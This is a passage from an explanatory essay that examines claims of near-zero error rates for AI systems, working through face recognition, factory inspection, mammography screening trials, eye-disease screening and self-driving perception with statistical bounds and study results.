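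Errors in the records are another limit. *Searching for Doppelgangers*, the later paper, was written without access to the original images and acknowledges uncertainty about how well the border staff had avoided mistakes. Daugman does not say whether duplicate registrations had been removed before he received the data. If someone had removed them because their codes were similar, any false matches between different people would have been removed too. The police in Abu Dhabi reported that other data eventually confirmed every match the system made at the border, but this depends on the judgement of the force that operates the system.

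### People and algorithms on twenty difficult pairs

Comparing the reliability of face algorithms and people requires error rates for both on the same pairs of photographs. Grother summarises a 2018 experiment by Phillips and colleagues, *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. It compared four algorithms developed between 2015 and 2017 with five groups of people: forensic face examiners, reviewers who make quicker comparisons, "super-recognisers" with an unusual gift for faces, fingerprint examiners, and students. The test had 20 pairs, 12 showing the same person and 8 showing different people.

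The measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher similarity rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The examiners, reviewers and super-recognisers were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference between the groups. Scores varied widely within each group, and four of the groups included people with a perfect score.

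Grother's heading for these results, "Algorithms >> humans", is too strong for this experiment, since no algorithm can beat a perfect score. Face algorithms have improved greatly since 2017 and would probably do better today, but 20 pairs are too few to measure by how much. NIST still runs new algorithms on them and warns in its report cards that the sample is small. The images are also public, so a developer could tune an algorithm to them.

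None of these scores is comparable to a false match rate of one in a million. An AUC measures how well someone ranks the pairs without setting a threshold, so it doesn't give a false match rate. Even if a person correctly rejected all 8 different-person pairs, the 95 percent upper bound on their false match rate would be about 31 percent. Testing more people on the same 8 pairs would show how people differ, but little about how they would do on other pairs of faces.

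The pairs were also chosen to be difficult. NIST described them in 2019 as "human-difficult", while its one-in-a-million setting is based on billions of pairs that nobody selected for resemblance. Suppose people wrongly accept 10 percent of difficult different-person pairs, only 1 random pair in 10,000 is that difficult, and people make no mistakes on the rest. Their false match rate on random pairs would then be 1 in 100,000, or 0.001 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that a person who often fails on a difficult test might have a very low error rate on random pairs. Conversely, an algorithm set to one in a million on random pairs wrongly matches almost all identical twins.

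A fair comparison would test humans and machines on the same random pairs of images, but no human could look at enough of them. The practical alternative is to test both on the same difficult pairs and compare their error rates only on those.

Grother nevertheless considers algorithms far better than people at comparing photographs of strangers, especially when the person is tired, untrained, rushed or looking at faces from an unfamiliar population. He thinks people may do better with faces they know well, with twins and siblings if the images are good, and at ruling out a match when a small feature appears in only one picture. This suggests that a person could catch some of the algorithm's mistakes.

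Adding a human reviewer reduces false matches by less than multiplying the two error rates would suggest. If an algorithm accepts one stranger in a million and a reviewer accepts one in ten, together they would accept one in ten million only if their errors were independent. But the algorithm passes on the strangers who look most like the person they are mistaken for, and these are likely to be difficult for the reviewer too.

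Many face search systems used in police investigations return a fixed number of candidates, such as eight, however low their scores. Grother points out that when the person in the picture is not in the database, these systems give a false alarm every time, and only the human reviewer can prevent a wrong identification. He cites Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, whom police arrested after face searches produced the wrong man.

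## Factory inspection: missed defects per million parts

Factories usually measure inspection by the number of defective parts they ship per million. This number depends on how many defective parts the factory makes as well as on its cameras. A plant with a mediocre camera can therefore publish a better figure than a plant with an excellent one if its moulds produce far fewer defects.

### Misses, false rejects and escapes

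Suppose a line makes a million parts, 100 of them defective, and a camera catches 90 of the defective ones. The factory ships the other 10. The escape rate, meaning the share of shipped parts that are defective, is about 10 per million, or 0.001 percent. The miss rate, meaning the share of defective parts that get past the camera, is 10 percent. Neither figure includes the false reject rate, which is the share of good parts that the camera rejects. If that rate is 1 percent, the factory also discards about 10,000 good parts.

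If *d* is the share of parts that are defective, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false reject rate, the escape rate is

*dm* / (*dm* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*))

When *d* and *f* are small, this is nearly *d* × *m*. In the example, discarding good parts raises the escape rate only from 10 to 10.1 per million.

The table gives the share of defects that inspection must catch for the factory to ship no more than 10 defective parts per million. The last column gives the escape rate if inspection catches 80 percent of defects, the figure usually quoted for human inspectors.

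| Defective parts made per million | Detection needed for an escape rate of 10 per million | Escape rate at 80 percent detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 2 per million |
| 100 | 90% | 20 per million |
| 1,000 | 99% | 200 per million |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 2,000 per million |

A factory that makes only 10 defective parts per million can claim a failure rate of 0.001 percent without inspecting anything.

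A human miss rate is a share of defective parts, while a machine's escape rate is a share of all parts, so comparing them directly is misleading. On a line with 100 defective parts per million, a machine with an escape rate of 0.001 percent lets through 10 defective parts per million, or 10 percent of the defects. A person who misses 20 percent of defects would let through 20. The machine therefore lets through half as many defects as the person, although the claim "People miss 20 percent of defects, and the machine fails in 0.001 percent of cases" makes it seem 20,000 times as reliable.

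*The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, notes that human inspectors become ineffective at detecting defects when only one part in a million is defective. Engineers then watch for the causes of defects. For example, a shift in the average size of the parts means defects will become more common, even if nobody has found one.

### A year without a faulty coil form

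*Cognex machine vision achieves zero error rate* (2004), an item in Sensor Review, describes a moulding machine at the German firm Walter Söhner. The machine makes about 5,000 plastic coil forms an hour for the car industry and had produced 62 million of them. Quality Magazine's *NDT Applications* (2005) opens with the same sentences, so the two articles evidently come from one text and are not independent evidence.

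Only the most recent half of the 62 million parts, about 31 million, went through the inspection system, according to Quality Magazine. The system used software from Cognex, a maker of industrial cameras. Two cameras photograph each part from different sides, and the software compares the part's contour with specified values to check that it is fully formed. This should find missing plastic, but it does not test for the wrong material or a weak spot inside a wall.

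The zero comes from Söhner's head of production, who said that the firm had not delivered a single faulty part in a year. Neither he nor the article explains how he would have known. The camera doesn't record the defects it misses, so he most likely relied on complaints from the customer about coil forms that disrupted the assembly line. The count would not include faulty parts that caused no trouble or that a worker threw away without reporting them.

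Even so, the claim about shipped parts is fairly strong. If the customer noticed every faulty part, having no complaints about 31 million parts gives the escape rate an upper bound of about 0.1 per million. If the customer noticed only one in a hundred, the bound is 9.7 per million, just below 0.001 percent. These bounds assume that faults occur independently, which is generous to the claim because a damaged mould keeps making the same faulty part until someone repairs it.

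The evidence about the camera is much weaker, because Söhner did not publish the number of rejected parts. If the machine made 100 defective parts per million, the camera inspected about 3,100 defective parts in the year and missed none, so the upper bound on its miss rate is about 0.1 percent. If the machine made one per million, there were only 31 defective parts, and the upper bound is about 9 percent. Söhner also did not publish the share of good parts rejected, although the operator can adjust how strict the inspection is.

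Another Cognex customer story in Quality Magazine is more informative because its figure is not zero. At Meister, which makes steel valve parts for car brakes, human inspection limited defective parts to about 1 in 1,000. After the company installed cameras, the rate of faulty parts delivered fell to 40 per million. That is still four times 0.001 percent, or about 1,500 faulty parts a year, but the two rates are easier to compare because the factory and the kind of part stayed the same. If people had caught 80 percent of defects and the lathes produced defects at the same rate as before, the cameras must have caught about 99.2 percent. The detailed fault analysis that came with the cameras may also have contributed to the improvement.

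Some claims are too vague to check. IndustryWeek's *Machine Vision Promises Nearly Flawless Quality Control* says a system at a Heineken bottling plant has "practically" a 0 percent failure rate at 80,000 bottles an hour. At that speed, a failure rate of 0.001 percent would be about 19 bottles in 24 hours, which might well count as practically zero. Readers also can't tell what the rate measures without knowing whether a failure means missing a defective bottle or rejecting a good one.

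### One error in 50,000 compressors

Landing AI, a company led by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, built a system to check refrigeration compressors for leaks. The factory fills each compressor with air and lowers it into a water tank, and an inspector looks for bubbles. Landing AI pointed a camera at the tank and trained one model to detect bubbles. A second model used indicator lights to detect whether the inspector had passed or rejected the compressor. When the system's result differed from the inspector's, an expert elsewhere reviewed the video.

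After two months of improvements, the company tested the system. In 50,000 high-confidence cases, its results differed from the human experts' judgments five times and were correct in four of them. The system gave no decision in another 3 percent of cases, which were left to people. Ng's own newsletter published the result, with the conclusion that the system outperformed the inspectors.

One known error in 50,000 is an observed rate of 0.002 percent, with an upper bound of about 0.0095 percent. Supporting a claim of less than 0.001 percent would have required a test more than nine times as large, with still only one error. The system's advantage over the inspectors is also uncertain. If both were equally reliable, the system would be right in at least four of five disagreements about 19 percent of the time.

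The bigger problem is that nobody reviewed the 49,995 cases in which the system and the people agreed. If both passed a leaking compressor, the test counted the decision as correct. Suppose 1 compressor in 100 leaks and 2 percent of the leaks produce bubbles too small for either to notice. Then both would miss 10 leaking compressors among the 50,000, and the system's true error rate would be 0.022 percent, eleven times the observed rate. Such errors could also persist, because the company added new training examples when the expert ruled against the system, and the expert never saw mistakes that the system shared with the inspector.

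People and cameras are likely to make the same mistakes when both have a poor view, such as through murky water. People may also disagree about what counts as a defect. In *AI Versus Human-Level Performance*, Ng describes how experts cannot always agree on whether a mark on the same product is a scratch. Bubbles are probably easier to agree on, and leaks can be checked independently. Industry Today's *How AI is Improving Leak Detection in Manufacturing* lists helium testing among the alternatives to the water tank. A factory could use such a test on a random sample of the compressors that both the inspector and the camera had passed. If none of 3,000 sampled compressors leaked, the rule of three would put the leak rate among all those passed below 1 in 1,000.

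Readers also can't work out the miss rate from the overall error rate. If 1 compressor in 1,000 leaked, the test contained about 50 leaking ones. In that case, if the system's one known error was a miss, its miss rate was 2 percent, with an upper bound of about 9 percent. Landing AI itself advises customers whose defects are rare to prefer measures based on precision (the share of flagged parts that are defective) and recall (the share of defects found). The published compressor result includes neither precision nor recall.

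### The 3 percent left to people

Abstention, or declining to decide, is sensible when a system's confidence roughly matches its accuracy, but it removes the hardest cases from the error rate. If the 50,000 confident decisions were 97 percent of the total, the system abstained about 1,550 times. If it had decided those cases too and got 5 percent of them wrong, it would have made about 78 errors in all. That is an error rate of 0.15 percent, roughly 75 times the published rate. A vendor can lower the quoted rate by raising the confidence required for a decision.

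The factory needs the error rate of the system and the people together. If the system abstains on a share *a* of cases, errs on a share *e* of the rest, and people err on a share *h* of the cases passed to them, the combined error rate is

(1 − *a*)*e* + *ah*

If *a* is 3 percent and the system never errs when confident, people would have to make fewer than one mistake in 3,000 to keep the combined rate below 0.001 percent. The lowest human error rate that See, Drury and colleagues give is 1 in 1,000, which would make the combined rate 0.003 percent. The 1 in 1,000 figure applies mainly to very simple accept-or-reject decisions, and the cases that a machine could not decide are unlikely to be simple.

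Dividing inspection between people and machines may still work better than using either alone. A paper by See, Drury and colleagues cites a 1983 study of jet-engine bearings in which neither unaided people nor full automation proved effective, and a 1993 study in which combinations of people, sensors and computers typically did better than any one of them.

### Where the 80 percent comes from

IndustryWeek says human inspectors "consistently" find only 80 percent of defects, citing multiple studies since the 1970s without naming any. Researchers including See and Drury trace the figure to a 1975 work by Drury and Fox, which they cite for error rates of 20 to 30 percent in most inspection tasks. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) summarises a review of research since the 1950s that See completed in 2012 for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. She also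 found that error rates of 20 to 30 percent were common.

The popular version gives only the favourable end of the range and treats all errors as misses. The second change is less serious because See found that inspectors miss defects more often than they reject good parts. The word "consistently" is wrong, since her review found large differences between inspectors, no defect that every inspector detected, and detection that varied over time. For liquid penetrant testing, in which a dye makes surface cracks visible, See, Drury and colleagues cite studies with detection rates of around 50 percent.

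See then ran an experiment on parts for nuclear weapons. The 100 test pieces were foil tabs that could have creases, tears or misplaced marks. The inspectors had at least a year's experience, trained until they were 90 percent accurate, and took about a minute per tab. In the preliminary results, accuracy ranged from about 10 to 90 percent depending on the type of defect. The experiment also tested a human form of abstention, in which a second inspector re-examined the tabs that the first had judged with low or medium confidence. The preliminary results suggested that this might improve overall accuracy. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015) reports the final study, which had 82 inspectors.

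A second inspector helps less if both inspectors find the same defects hard to spot. Zuech (2006), in *The Case for Machine Vision vs. Human Vision*, recalls an experiment in which people picked black ping-pong balls out of a stream of white ones and missed nearly 15 percent of the black balls. Two people working together still missed about 5 percent, but would have missed just over 2 percent if their errors had been independent. These numbers deserve little weight because Zuech was writing from memory for a trade association of machine-vision companies.

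### People miss more when there is less to find

People miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools among other objects on a noisy background missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when 1 picture in 100 did. In a later experiment with X-ray images of luggage, the miss rate for rare targets reached 46 percent. Training does not remove the effect, which Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues also found among professionals in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013).

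*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, so misses increased and false alarms usually fell. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not change reliably. Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, so the average effect is probably too large. The effect was stronger in experiments where people learned after every picture whether they had been right. Factory inspectors rarely get such feedback, so they may be affected less than laboratory volunteers.

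But factory defects can be far rarer than the rare targets in these experiments, which appeared in at least 1 percent of pictures. At 100 defective parts per million, only 0.01 percent of parts are defective. Evidence from a baggage-screening game suggests that people miss an even larger share of targets when they appear less than 1 percent of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92 percent of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

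Cameras have an advantage when defects are rare, because software with a fixed threshold is as likely to catch a given defect after a million good parts as after ten, while a person becomes less likely to. So a human miss rate from a test in which half the parts are bad is probably lower than the rate on a line where almost none are.

### Planting defects on purpose

Neither customer complaints nor agreement with an expert measures the miss rate. To measure it, a tester needs parts known to be defective. Waiting for them to come off the line is slow, because a line with 100 defective parts per million makes 290,000 parts for every 29 defective ones, and someone would have to find all 29 without using the camera under test. The practical method is to plant parts with known defects among good ones and count how many the inspection catches.

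NASA requires inspectors to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they detect more than 90 percent of certain critical flaws. In the usual test, an inspector must find every one of 29 flawed specimens. The test uses 29 because an inspector who detects exactly 90 percent of flaws would find 29 in a row with probability 0.9^29, or 4.7 percent. For 28, the probability is 5.2 percent, just over the 5 percent limit. A test that permits one miss needs 46 specimens.

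This test, like any that permits no errors, fails many inspectors who meet the limit. An inspector who finds 95 percent of flaws has a 23 percent chance of finding all 29. An inspector who rejected every part would pass, so the test must also include good parts.

If a factory knows that it makes no more than 100 defective parts per million, an inspection system that misses fewer than 10 percent of defects will keep the escape rate, the share of shipped parts that are defective, below 0.001 percent. Catching all 29 planted defects in a test is enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the miss rate is below 10 percent. Testing the escape rate directly with the same confidence would take about 299,600 shipped parts, each checked by some perfect method, with no defects found. The smaller test depends on the factory's estimate of its defect rate, and on planted defects that are as hard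 to see as the real ones.

How hard a defect is to see depends largely on its size. AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, part of a handbook on cracks in aircraft structures, therefore describes a second approach, which is to fit a probability-of-detection curve. The tester uses cracks of many sizes and estimates the chance of detecting each size. One common form of the curve is

POD(*a*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*α* + *β* ln *a*))

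where *a* is the size of the crack and the test results determine *α* and *β*. If such a curve reaches 50 percent at 1 millimetre and 90 percent at 2 millimetres, it gives 10 percent at half a millimetre and 98.8 percent at 4 millimetres. "Ninety percent detection" is thus incomplete without a size, and a tester who plants only large cracks can get almost any rate he likes. AFGROW adds that a curve based on size alone ignores the other influences on detection, which make the result less certain.

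The planted defects also have to change periodically, because inspectors learn them. Zuech describes how British airport screeners improved over several months at finding 250 images of weapons inserted into X-ray pictures of bags. When the testers introduced new images of the same kinds of weapon, performance fell to its starting level. In a laboratory experiment, 88 participants missed three times as many new items as familiar ones. Software trained on the planted parts would have the same advantage in the test.

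Light, cameras and products also change. Quality Magazine describes the Cognex software as unaffected by fluctuating light, but reports no test of this. Landing AI's engineers put printed codes on the corners of the water tank so that one model could detect a shift in the camera, and lit the tank so that another could detect murky water. They also processed the video to highlight moving bubbles, which the system had trouble distinguishing from metal beads left over from manufacturing. Meister's technicians have to train their cameras on new defects and adjust the settings for 15 types of part. After any such change, the factory can run the planted parts again. Söhner's cameras check a coil form in a tenth of a second, so 29 of them would take about three seconds.

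## Breast screening and eye disease: when the correct answer is itself uncertain

A factory can plant parts with known defects and count how many the camera detects. Breast screening has no equivalent test, because nobody knows on the day of the X-ray which women have cancer. It can take two or three years to find out, and some cases are never settled.

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every two or three years. In most European countries, two radiologists read each mammogram. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

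### Right 99.4 percent of the time without looking

If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, a program that labels every woman cancer-free is right 99.4 percent of the time but misses every cancer. Screening studies therefore report two rates. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader or program flags, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who are not flagged. This program has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100 percent.

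Because cancer is rare, a program can also miss many cases and still be correct in nearly all of its "normal" results. Suppose 6 of 1,000 women have cancer, and a program misses half of the cancers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the healthy women. It will call about 947 women normal, and 3 of them will have cancer, so about 99.7 percent of its normal results will be correct.

Hovda, Larsen and colleagues ran a commercial AI program on Norwegian mammograms from 2004 to 2021 for their study *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (2025). Radiologists had found 5,977 cancers at screening, or 5.9 per 1,000 examinations. Another 1,812 were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed within two years of a screening that had found no cancer. The table shows what would have happened if the program had called the least suspicious examinations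 normal. The last two columns, calculated from the study's counts, give the share of those normal results that would have been wrong.

| Examinations called normal | Cancers found at screening among them | All cancers among them | Wrong, counting cancers found at screening | Wrong, counting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 423 | 1,539 | 0.046% | 0.17% |
| 80% | 200 | 1,038 | 0.025% | 0.13% |
| 70% | 107 | 732 | 0.015% | 0.10% |
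| 50% | 21 | 363 | 0.004% | 0.07% |

When the program calls 70 percent of examinations normal, 99.9 percent of those results are correct, but they include 9.4 percent of all the cancers. If examinations were called normal at random, 99.2 percent of those results would be correct. From the figures in the last row, a vendor who counted only the cancers that radiologists found at the time could claim an error rate of 0.004 percent, not far from 0.001 percent. Including the interval cancers makes the rate 17 times as high for the same program and images.

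### Waiting for the answer

If a woman is recalled, doctors can usually determine whether she has cancer by taking more images and, if they still suspect it, doing a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a sample of tissue. Women who are not recalled have no biopsy, so the only way to check their result is to wait and see whether a cancer appears.

An interval cancer is not always a reader's mistake. It may have been plain on the old mammogram, too faint for a reasonable reader to act on, or it may have grown afterwards. Reviewers tell these cases apart by looking at the old image again, knowing that the woman has cancer, and their verdict is another expert opinion. A slow-growing cancer may go undetected through both the screening and the two years of follow-up. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* counted a mammogram as free of cancer only after two further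 negative screening rounds, which meant up to six years of follow-up.

How long researchers wait for cancers to appear can change a program's score more than improving the program does. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, which screens women every three years. They followed the women for 39 months and counted 2,001 cancers: 876 found at the original screening, 336 between rounds and 789 at the next round. The system flagged 91.3 percent of the first group but only about 25 percent of the other two, so its sensitivity drops to 54.1 percent when all three groups count. By that same measure, the first human reader's sensitivity was 43.7 percent.

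Both ways of counting have a flaw. The long follow-up counts as reader misses some cancers that did not exist at the time of the X-ray. The short one treats the radiologists' findings as the correct answer, so their joint decision has a sensitivity of 100 percent by definition. If a program spots a cancer they overlooked, the finding is not counted as correct and may be counted as a false positive.

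A program can also correctly flag a woman who has cancer but mark the wrong place. Of the interval cancers that Google's system flagged, 12 percent later appeared in the breast it had not marked, and it had marked the exact site of only 58 percent. The number of misses was also uncertain. Kelly and colleagues found that local databases could lack interval cancers, so they added known cases until each screening service matched its nationally reported rate.

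A Swedish study of three commercial systems concluded that about 20 percent of breast cancers show signs visible to AI some six years before diagnosis, according to *AI Could Provide 'Early Alert' for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance* (2026), a press release from RSNA, a radiologists' society. This figure needs a correction for chance, because at the setting used, the systems also flagged 10 percent of the women who remained free of cancer. Flagging women at random at that rate would also catch about 10 percent of future cancers, so only the excess, about 10 percentage points, is evidence of an early sign.

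### How often radiologists miss cancers and disagree

In Norway, double reading found 76.7 percent of the known cancers if every interval cancer counts as a miss. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme, also with two readers, found between 69.9 and 71.7 percent in 2011–2016. The British first reader's 43.7 percent is the score of one person and counts cancers found up to 39 months later, so it does not mean that British radiologists are much worse.

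Clinics varied around these averages. Of the ten Norwegian centres, the one that recalled the fewest women, 1.9 percent, found 71 percent of its known cancers, and the one that recalled the most, 4.2 percent, found 79 percent. The usual trade-off between false positives and false negatives may explain that difference, but not why another centre found 82 percent while recalling only 2.9 percent. Its radiologists may have been better, or its patients' cancers may have been easier to see.

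The best measure of disagreement in the British data comes from a service where the second reader could not see the first reader's decision and only disagreements went to a panel. The panel received 3.4 percent of the examinations, so two qualified readers disagreed about whether to recall a woman roughly once in 30 examinations. That rate is 3,400 times a machine failure rate of 0.001 percent.

Whether a machine beats radiologists also depends on which radiologists it is compared with. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that one program working alone outperformed 61 percent of 101 radiologists in earlier reader studies. Such studies usually contain a far higher proportion of cancers than a clinic sees, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common.

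### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on AI in breast screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. After 19 exclusions, 105,915 women remained.

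In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist then read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. About 90 percent of examinations went to a single reader. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

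| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that radiologists' reading workload was 44.2 percent lower with AI. The increase in cancers found has a 95 percent interval of 9 to 51 percent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

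The result for interval cancers is weaker. The trial was large enough to test whether AI increased them by more than 20 percent, a limit set in advance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so AI passed, though not by a wide margin. Lund University's announcement of the results, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, has the subtitle "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group did have fewer interval cancers, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

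The higher sensitivity with AI comes more from extra cancers found at screening than from fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 339 cancers found at screening with AI and 265 without, and to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. AI thus found about 74 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. If all 74 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 74. Even the most favourable end of the confidence interval allows a fall of only about 33.

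Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening or not at all. Measured sensitivity rises whether screening finds a dangerous cancer two years early, which can save a life, or one that would never have caused harm, which leads to needless treatment. Sánchez notes that none of the three published MASAI analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of such harmless cancers. The interval cancers in the AI group were less often invasive or large, which is encouraging, but the trial reports these differences only descriptively.

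MASAI is good evidence that this software and one radiologist can replace two radiologists for most mammograms in a screening programme like Sweden's. Results elsewhere also support using AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a non-randomised German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, while recalls hardly changed.

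The trial gives no error rate for the program alone, because a radiologist read every examination. No one can calculate that rate from the combined result either, because the radiologists saw the program's score and marks and may have followed them. Sánchez reviews experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, which are the cases where a second check is most needed.

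### Scans that no radiologist reads

A Spanish study of 31,301 women went further than MASAI by treating the program's "low risk" result as final. Radiologists read only the remaining third of the examinations, twice and with AI support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, an article for a radiology news site, that their workload fell by 63.6 percent. Compared with ordinary double reading, cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women and recalls rose from 48 to 55, or seven more recalls for each additional cancer. These detection rates do not include cancers that surfaced later, which would reveal most of the mistakes among the mammograms that no radiologist read.

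In the Norwegian data, if the program had dismissed 70 percent of the examinations without a radiologist reading them, it would have missed 107 cancers that radiologists found, and sensitivity would have fallen from 76.7 to 75.3 percent. In 12 of those cases, both radiologists had independently rated the image at least moderately suspicious. The program could also have helped. The 3 percent of examinations it rated most suspicious included 344 interval cancers, and both radiologists had given 226 of them the lowest possible rating. People and programs miss partly different cancers, much as people and ImageNet models fail on different photographs.

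A program can also make the first decision on every mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which AI and radiologists assessed the same women, AI alone led to 0.98 times as many detected cancers as two radiologists, with a 95 percent interval of 0.93 to 1.04. This is strong evidence that a program can match two radiologists at finding the cancers that screening currently finds, but it doesn't show that either finds nearly all the cancers present.

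Newer software may be improving mainly on the easier part of the task. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one program. The share of cancers found at screening that received the highest risk score rose from 87.1 percent with the older version to 93.5 percent with the newer one. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share barely changed, from 45.0 to 44.5 percent. A vendor that tested only on cancers found by radiologists would report that the program had halved its misses.

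For chest X-rays, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives an average sensitivity of 97.8 percent for programs that sort images without a radiologist, which means they miss an average of 22 in every 1,000 abnormal X-rays. Radiologists' sensitivity ranged from 53.6 to 95.5 percent, but the figures for programs and radiologists come from different studies. The share of X-rays that the programs handled alone ranged from 15.0 to 99.8 percent.

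AI has a longer record of working alone in eye disease. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. Sánchez reports that in a trial with 900 diabetic patients, a program that gave results without a specialist had a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent, which met the targets agreed with the US regulator. It missed about one case in eight and flagged about one healthy patient in eleven. The reference answer is less certain here than for a biopsied tumour, because it comes from experts grading images, with no tissue sample to confirm their judgement.

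### Different clinics and newer machines

Google's eye-disease program was an early example of how a clinic can differ from a test set. When Beede and colleagues (2020) observed it in Thai clinics, it rejected many of the nurses' photographs as too poor to grade. The program's error rate excludes these cases, just as Landing AI's excludes the compressors its system left to people.

Hospitals also differ in ways that people barely notice. In the Camelyon17 test, part of a 2021 collection of tests called WILDS, a program is trained to recognise tumour tissue on microscope slides from several hospitals and then tested on slides from another hospital. Standard programs were much less accurate on the new hospital's slides, which were stained and scanned differently.

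A newer system has shown the same problem. After the large test on stored mammograms, Kelly and colleagues connected Google's breast-screening system to 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, where it read new mammograms without influencing any woman's care. The team had set its threshold using images from about eight years earlier. In the first weeks, the system would have recalled 11.3 percent of women at one screening service and 12.3 percent at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 percent.

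Newer X-ray machines were one cause. In the stored images, the system's recall rate was 6.3 percent on an older model and 10.9 percent on a newer one from the same manufacturer. The radiologists also recalled fewer healthy women than before.

The system still ranked images about as well as before, but the old threshold no longer suited its scores. In both periods, a breast with cancer had about a 98 percent chance of scoring higher than one without, counting only cancers found at screening. After the team raised the threshold, the system's recall rate fell to 6.7 percent at the first service, which met the aim of staying within two percentage points of the human reader. At the second service it fell only to 10 percent, still more than five points above the human reader's rate. The team had to use recall rates to adjust the threshold because it would take years to learn which women had cancer.

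### Whether anyone could demonstrate 0.001 percent

Testing a program against radiologists' judgement cannot establish an overall error rate of 0.001 percent. The program would have to read about 299,600 examinations without an error. At the British rate of disagreement, two readers would differ on about 10,200 of them. Even if a panel settled 99 percent of those correctly, the answer key would contain about 100 mistakes, far too many for a test that allows no errors.

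Later diagnoses are a firmer standard than opinions. A tester could count as a failure any cancer diagnosed within two years of a normal result, without having to judge whether the old image showed anything. But the resulting rate would include cancers that grew after the X-ray, which no reader could have seen. In the Norwegian data, even the half of examinations that the program scored as lowest risk had a rate of 0.07 percent, about 70 times the 0.001 percent target. To reach that target, the program would have to identify a group of women whose cancer rate was less than 1/700 of the average.

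A miss rate below 0.001 percent is even harder to demonstrate, because only women with cancer count toward the test. At about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, a test with the required 299,600 cancers would need some 37 million examinations. Britain carries out about 2.1 million a year, according to HeadTopics' *England launches world's largest AI breast cancer screening trial with 700,000 women*, so the test would take nearly 18 years. In that time, the clinics would replace their X-ray machines and the vendor would replace its software. The new English trial, which tests whether one specialist with AI can replace two specialists for most images, should include about 5,600 cancers. Even if the specialists and the AI missed none of them, the upper bound on their miss rate would be about 0.05 percent.

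## Self-driving perception: from errors per frame to failures per hour

A self-driving car takes a new picture of the road many times a second, so it can usually miss an object in one frame without harm, whereas a woman whose cancer is missed at screening may wait two or three years for the next X-ray. People on the road care about crashes per hour or per mile. To convert errors per frame into crashes per hour, an engineer has to know how long misses last and how often they coincide with danger.

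### From a missed frame to a crash

A car's perception system turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. A detector searches each frame for objects, and a tracker links the detections over time. If the detector misses a car in one frame, the tracker usually keeps that car on the list for a moment, at a position predicted from its last known speed. The miss then has no effect on the planning software, which decides when to brake. But if the gap is long, or the detector never saw the object at all, the object won't be on the list and the planning software won't brake for it.

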